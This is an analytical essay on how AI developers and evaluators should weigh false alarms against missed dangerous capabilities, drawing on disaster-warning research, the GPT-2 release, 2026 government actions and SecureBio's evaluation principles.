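The size of these effects does not carry over to AI. A tornado warning proves right or wrong within hours, and people in some areas live through dozens. A leading developer announces a few verdicts a year, mostly to officials, journalists and other specialists, and nothing shows whether they were right. With no track record to consult, the audience has to rely on its impression of the developer, and the tornado surveys suggest that such impressions can be far from the truth.

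A few dramatic false alarms may create that impression. The science magazine Nautilus describes the town of Carnation, Washington, where a dam-failure siren sounded falsely eight times in four years. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming. Yet the town's senior centre says the alarms left it better prepared. After Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, at least one resident lost all trust in the agency that sent it, while others said they would be better prepared next time.

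Evaluators can count lost credibility as part of the harm of a false alarm. Suppose a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, so that evaluators should warn when the probability of a hazardous capability is above about 2%. Suppose each false alarm also lowers the chance that people heed the next true warning by two percentage points, and there is an even chance that a true warning comes before they forget the false one. This adds 0.02 × 0.5 × 50 = 0.5 to the false alarm's original harm of 1, which raises the cut-off to about 2.9%. Although the numbers are invented, they show that a moderate cry-wolf effect justifies warning slightly less readily, but not waiting for proof.

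Misses also damage trust. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023), players of an online game spent points on protection against extreme seasons. Players whose forecasts often raised false alarms bought less protection than players with accurate forecasts. Players whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons bought more, even when a safe season was forecast, because they had stopped believing the forecasts.

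If an attacker used a model that its developer had cleared, officials might stop believing any developer's clearances and restrict harmless models as well, so one visible miss would lead to a series of false alarms. If this increased the harm from a miss by half in the example above, the cut-off would fall back to about 2%. Credibility shifts the cut-off only when losing it adds proportionally more to the harm from one error than from the other, and nobody has measured that for AI.

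### Four real false alarms out of 88

Critics of precaution often argue that regulators have a long record of false alarms. Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, examined 88 cases that critics had cited as examples. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected danger did not exist.

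Four of the 88 cases qualified: the 1976 US vaccination campaign against swine flu, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and extra maize planting in 1971 against a crop disease that did not return. The danger was real in about a third of the 88, and the evidence was still unsettled in another third. Most of the rest were alarms that no regulator had acted on, or cases where the critics had considered only one of several risks.

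Hansen and Tickner considered roughly 33 of the 88 cases settled, and four of those, about 12%, were false alarms. The false-alarm rate excludes the unsettled cases because they could prove to be either real risks or false alarms. The 12% figure depends heavily on how they sorted the cases. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised an earlier article on the same 88 cases for calling risks "real" on weak grounds, such as a disputed statistical association or a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption. If ten of the "real" dangers were actually harmless, the share of false alarms would rise from 12% to 42%.

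The definition also makes a false alarm hard to establish, because someone has to show with high confidence that a thing is harmless. According to Hansen and Tickner, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" category. AI evaluators face the same difficulty when they try to rule out a capability. The review is good evidence that many alleged false alarms were not false alarms, but much weaker evidence for its conclusion that false alarms are rare, because it examined cases chosen by critics rather than a random sample of regulators' decisions.

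The chapter lists the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine as an alarm on which regulators never acted. The Scientific Alliance, a campaign group, attacked the review in an opinion piece for Cambridge Network, wrongly claiming that it treated the scare as unsettled. The scare does reveal a gap in the definition, because a false alarm can do harm without any official restriction. Fewer British parents vaccinated their children, even though no regulator had restricted the vaccine. A mistaken warning about an AI model could likewise frighten people away from useful medical or scientific work.

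The swine flu case shows why an evaluator should judge a warning by what people knew at the time. Twelve soldiers in New Jersey fell ill with a virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine. The epidemic never came, and the campaign led to some deaths.

Earlier flu pandemics had cost the United States $7 billion in 1957 and $3.9 billion in 1968. If the vaccine could have prevented losses on that scale, the campaign was worth its price, ignoring side effects, if the chance of a pandemic was above roughly 2% to 3.5%. Buying the vaccine is therefore easier to defend than injecting it at once. One adviser suggested stockpiling the doses until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea because its leaders thought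 distribution would take too long.

### When a precaution works

Successful precautions often look like false alarms afterwards, because the harm they prevented never appears. In the late 1970s, scientists found that nitrites, used to cure bacon, could form cancer-causing chemicals. Rather than ban nitrites, which also prevent botulism, American regulators required producers to use less and to add a form of vitamin C that blocks the reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no measurable amounts of the chemicals. Two critics later called the affair one of the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times", but Hansen and Tickner see it as good risk management.

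The same will happen with AI models, because a year without an attack is weak evidence about whether a restricted model was dangerous. Righetti estimates the yearly risk of an epidemic attack at about 0.15% without a dangerous model and 1.05% with one that has no safeguards. On these estimates, someone who thinks a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous should lower that figure only to 49.8% if the model is available without safeguards for a year and no attack occurs. A year without an attack is even weaker evidence if the model has safeguards, so only further tests can show whether the alarm was false.

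### GPT-2

The best-known alleged false alarm in AI was about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI first published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two young researchers had trained and published their own copy.

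OpenAI had called its decision to withhold GPT-2 an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. Journalists wrote headlines calling the model "too dangerous to release", and critics accused the company of seeking publicity. GPT-2 was almost certainly less dangerous than the headlines implied, since far more capable models are now free to download. But withholding it for nine months did little harm because it had few practical uses, and when a false alarm does so little harm, evaluators should set a low cut-off. The lasting damage was to OpenAI's credibility, because most readers never learned of its uncertainty and remembered a confident prediction that failed.

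### Who gains from which verdict

Critics accuse developers of exaggerating danger for gain. A model that could help build a weapon sounds powerful, which may impress investors, and the rules that follow may burden rivals. Park (2026), in *Anthropic Tightens and Loosens Fable 5 Biology Safeguards on the Same Day*, calls Anthropic's safety positioning an "investor narrative" ahead of its planned share offering. Park infers this from timing and offers no evidence of intent. Blocking most of a model's biology answers would also be a poor way to promote it, given the loud complaints from users.

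Ho and Berg made the opposite charge about testing, that developers have a commercial interest in finding their models safe. Critics have an obvious example in Anthropic, which rewrote its CB-2 threshold shortly before judging that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of it.

A developer can exaggerate the dangers of AI in general and still understate those of its own products. General warnings cost it nothing, while finding that a particular product has crossed a capability threshold costs it money. A warning therefore deserves more weight when the developer gives up sales because of it, and a clearance deserves less when the developer profits from it.

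These incentives affect how strong a verdict is as evidence. Suppose an independent evaluator clears 90% of harmless models and wrongly clears 20% of hazardous ones. Its clearance lowers a 10% probability of hazard to 2.4%. If a developer also clears 90% of harmless models, but commercial pressure leads it to clear 50% of hazardous ones, its clearance lowers the probability only to 5.8%. A reader who tolerates at most a 3% probability of hazard should accept the first clearance but not the second, even if the two reports use identical words.

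### What governments did in 2026

American officials reacted very differently to two Anthropic releases. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to Claude Mythos so they could fix weaknesses in important software before attackers found them. SecureBio calls this "an ad hoc success" that depended on one company's choices.

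Two months later, officials raised fears in private talks that users could get around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic withdrew it worldwide instead. The department has since lifted its restrictions but can reimpose them. The worry was mainly about cyberattacks, so the episode did not test anyone's biological assessment. Because the government did not publish its evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the order was a false alarm or what would lead the department to issue another.

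Park reports that a White House framework completed on August 4 asks developers of closed models to submit to a voluntary 30-day review and exempts open-weight models. The article appeared in Forkast, a minor outlet, so the details call for some caution. If the account is right, the framework has its priorities backwards on missed capabilities, because mistakes about open models are the hardest to correct. In September, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) still described the American system as one of voluntary consultations, and reported growing calls for the government to review new models and set safety standards.

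The European Union has more formal power. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself, require providers to reduce serious risks, restrict a model's availability, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the United States, SecureBio points out, nothing ensures that developers act on outside auditors' findings, and companies often decide what the auditors may test. SecureBio wants the federal government to require independent biological tests of any model the government buys or uses.

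### Writing a verdict that people can check

Much of the disagreement about published verdicts comes from wording. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) quotes RAND's Steph Guerra, who told Axios in August that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". A few weeks later, Bettelheim and Owens cited a survey in which 70% of national-security experts thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. Both statements can be true, because AI can raise a risk without crossing a threshold, and the experts were partly talking about the future.

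The invented figures below show how a report could replace vague phrases with ones that a reader can use.

| Vague wording | More useful wording |
|---|---|
| We cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. | We put the probability at 8%, with a plausible range of 3% to 20%. |
| We are adding safeguards out of caution. | We think a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, so we restrict any model above 2%. |
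| The model gave substantial help. | Shown: novices wrote better plans with it. Not ruled out: it would help them in a laboratory, which we have not tested. |
| We will keep the decision under review. | We will relax the safeguards if the laboratory trial due in June finds a gain of less than five percentage points, with a margin of error small enough to exclude ten. |

Reporting the probability lets readers apply their own cost ratio, and reporting the range lets them see whether the exact figure matters. Someone whose ratio is 50 to 1 would restrict the model even at 3%, and someone whose ratio is 3 to 1 would release it even at 20%, so neither has reason to argue about the exact figure. It does matter to people with ratios in between, and for them a better test would be worth paying for.

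Developers have a practical reason to avoid publishing probabilities. If a company publishes an 8% chance of a dangerous capability and releases the model anyway, anyone who later sues the company can use that figure as evidence. SecureBio has proposed protecting developers from some liability if they submit to testing and fix what the testers find, which would weaken that reason.

The most important distinction for later credibility is between a danger that has been shown and one that has not been ruled out. When Anthropic restricted Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said only that it could not rule out the danger. That statement would remain true even if the model were later found to be harmless. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic similarly distinguished evidence that state-linked researchers were evading its controls from evidence of an imminent threat. Developers should make this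 distinction in the first sentence of an announcement, because headlines rarely include distinctions made deep in a report.

Explaining a warning may also soften the reaction if it proves false. Most people in Trainor's survey understood that a false alarm is a predicted event that did not happen, and over three-quarters of those also talked about blame, unprompted. Some thought such warnings were unjustified, and others thought the forecaster had been right to warn. A developer can't choose which view people take, but people who never learn why it issued a warning have little basis for thinking it was right to do so.

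### Outside checks and sensitive detail

Readers can't check most of the evidence behind a verdict on a model's weapons capabilities, so they need someone independent to check it. SecureBio has published the principles it follows when it tests models before release. These principles build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association SecureBio belongs to.

SecureBio asks developers for a version of the model without safety filters or safety training, and says in its report if its access was not good enough. It accepts money to cover the cost of some assessments, discloses whether it did, and refuses any payment that depends on the result. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio leaves something out, it states whether the omission affects its conclusions. It also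 publishes corrections, and keeps some test questions within the group so that it can detect a model trained on the others.

These rules guard against both misses and false alarms, but SecureBio helped write the standard it follows and depends on developers for access. Its principles also do not commit it to stating a probability or how much worse one error would be than the other.

Publishing the details of these evaluations can be dangerous. An attacker could learn from a full transcript of a model helping an expert, and could even use a ranking of models by weapons-related skill to choose one. SecureBio withholds material that it considers hazardous, after consulting academics, civil society groups or governments where necessary. It also gives developers only summary scores, which prevents them from training on particular questions but makes the scores harder for anyone else to check.

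The details readers need most are seldom dangerous to publish. The Claude Opus 4 trial left out the range of its scoring scale, which would have helped no attacker. The same is true of the number of participants, the margins of error, how often graders agreed, the computing budget and the pass marks. A developer can publish all of these and show the questions and transcripts only to vetted reviewers, as Anthropic did when outsiders examined its verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1 and found the token budget too small. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies that transparency can reduce scepticism about both a message and its source. Publishing criticism from such reviewers is more convincing proof of transparency than a promise to be open.

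### Going back over old verdicts

Weather services can calculate their false-alarm ratio because they can compare every warning with the weather that followed. Developers don't automatically get such a check on their warnings, so they have to create one. They could run the strongest new tests on models they judged a year or two ago, and publish the revised probability that each model is hazardous beside the original one. If the original verdict on a restricted model now looks like a false alarm, the developer can relax the safeguards. If a cleared model now looks hazardous, the developer can add safeguards, provided it still controls the weights.

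A faster method is to accompany each verdict with predictions that can soon be checked. An evaluator could give a probability that novices in a planned trial will succeed more than 15% of the time, that outside experts will find a way past the classifiers within three months, or that reviewers will judge at least half of a sample of blocked requests harmless. Five predictions for each of six models would give 30 results in a year or so. If the evaluator gave each an 80% probability, about 24 should come true. If only 15 did, readers would know to distrust the evaluator's confidence about weapons without having to wait for an attack.
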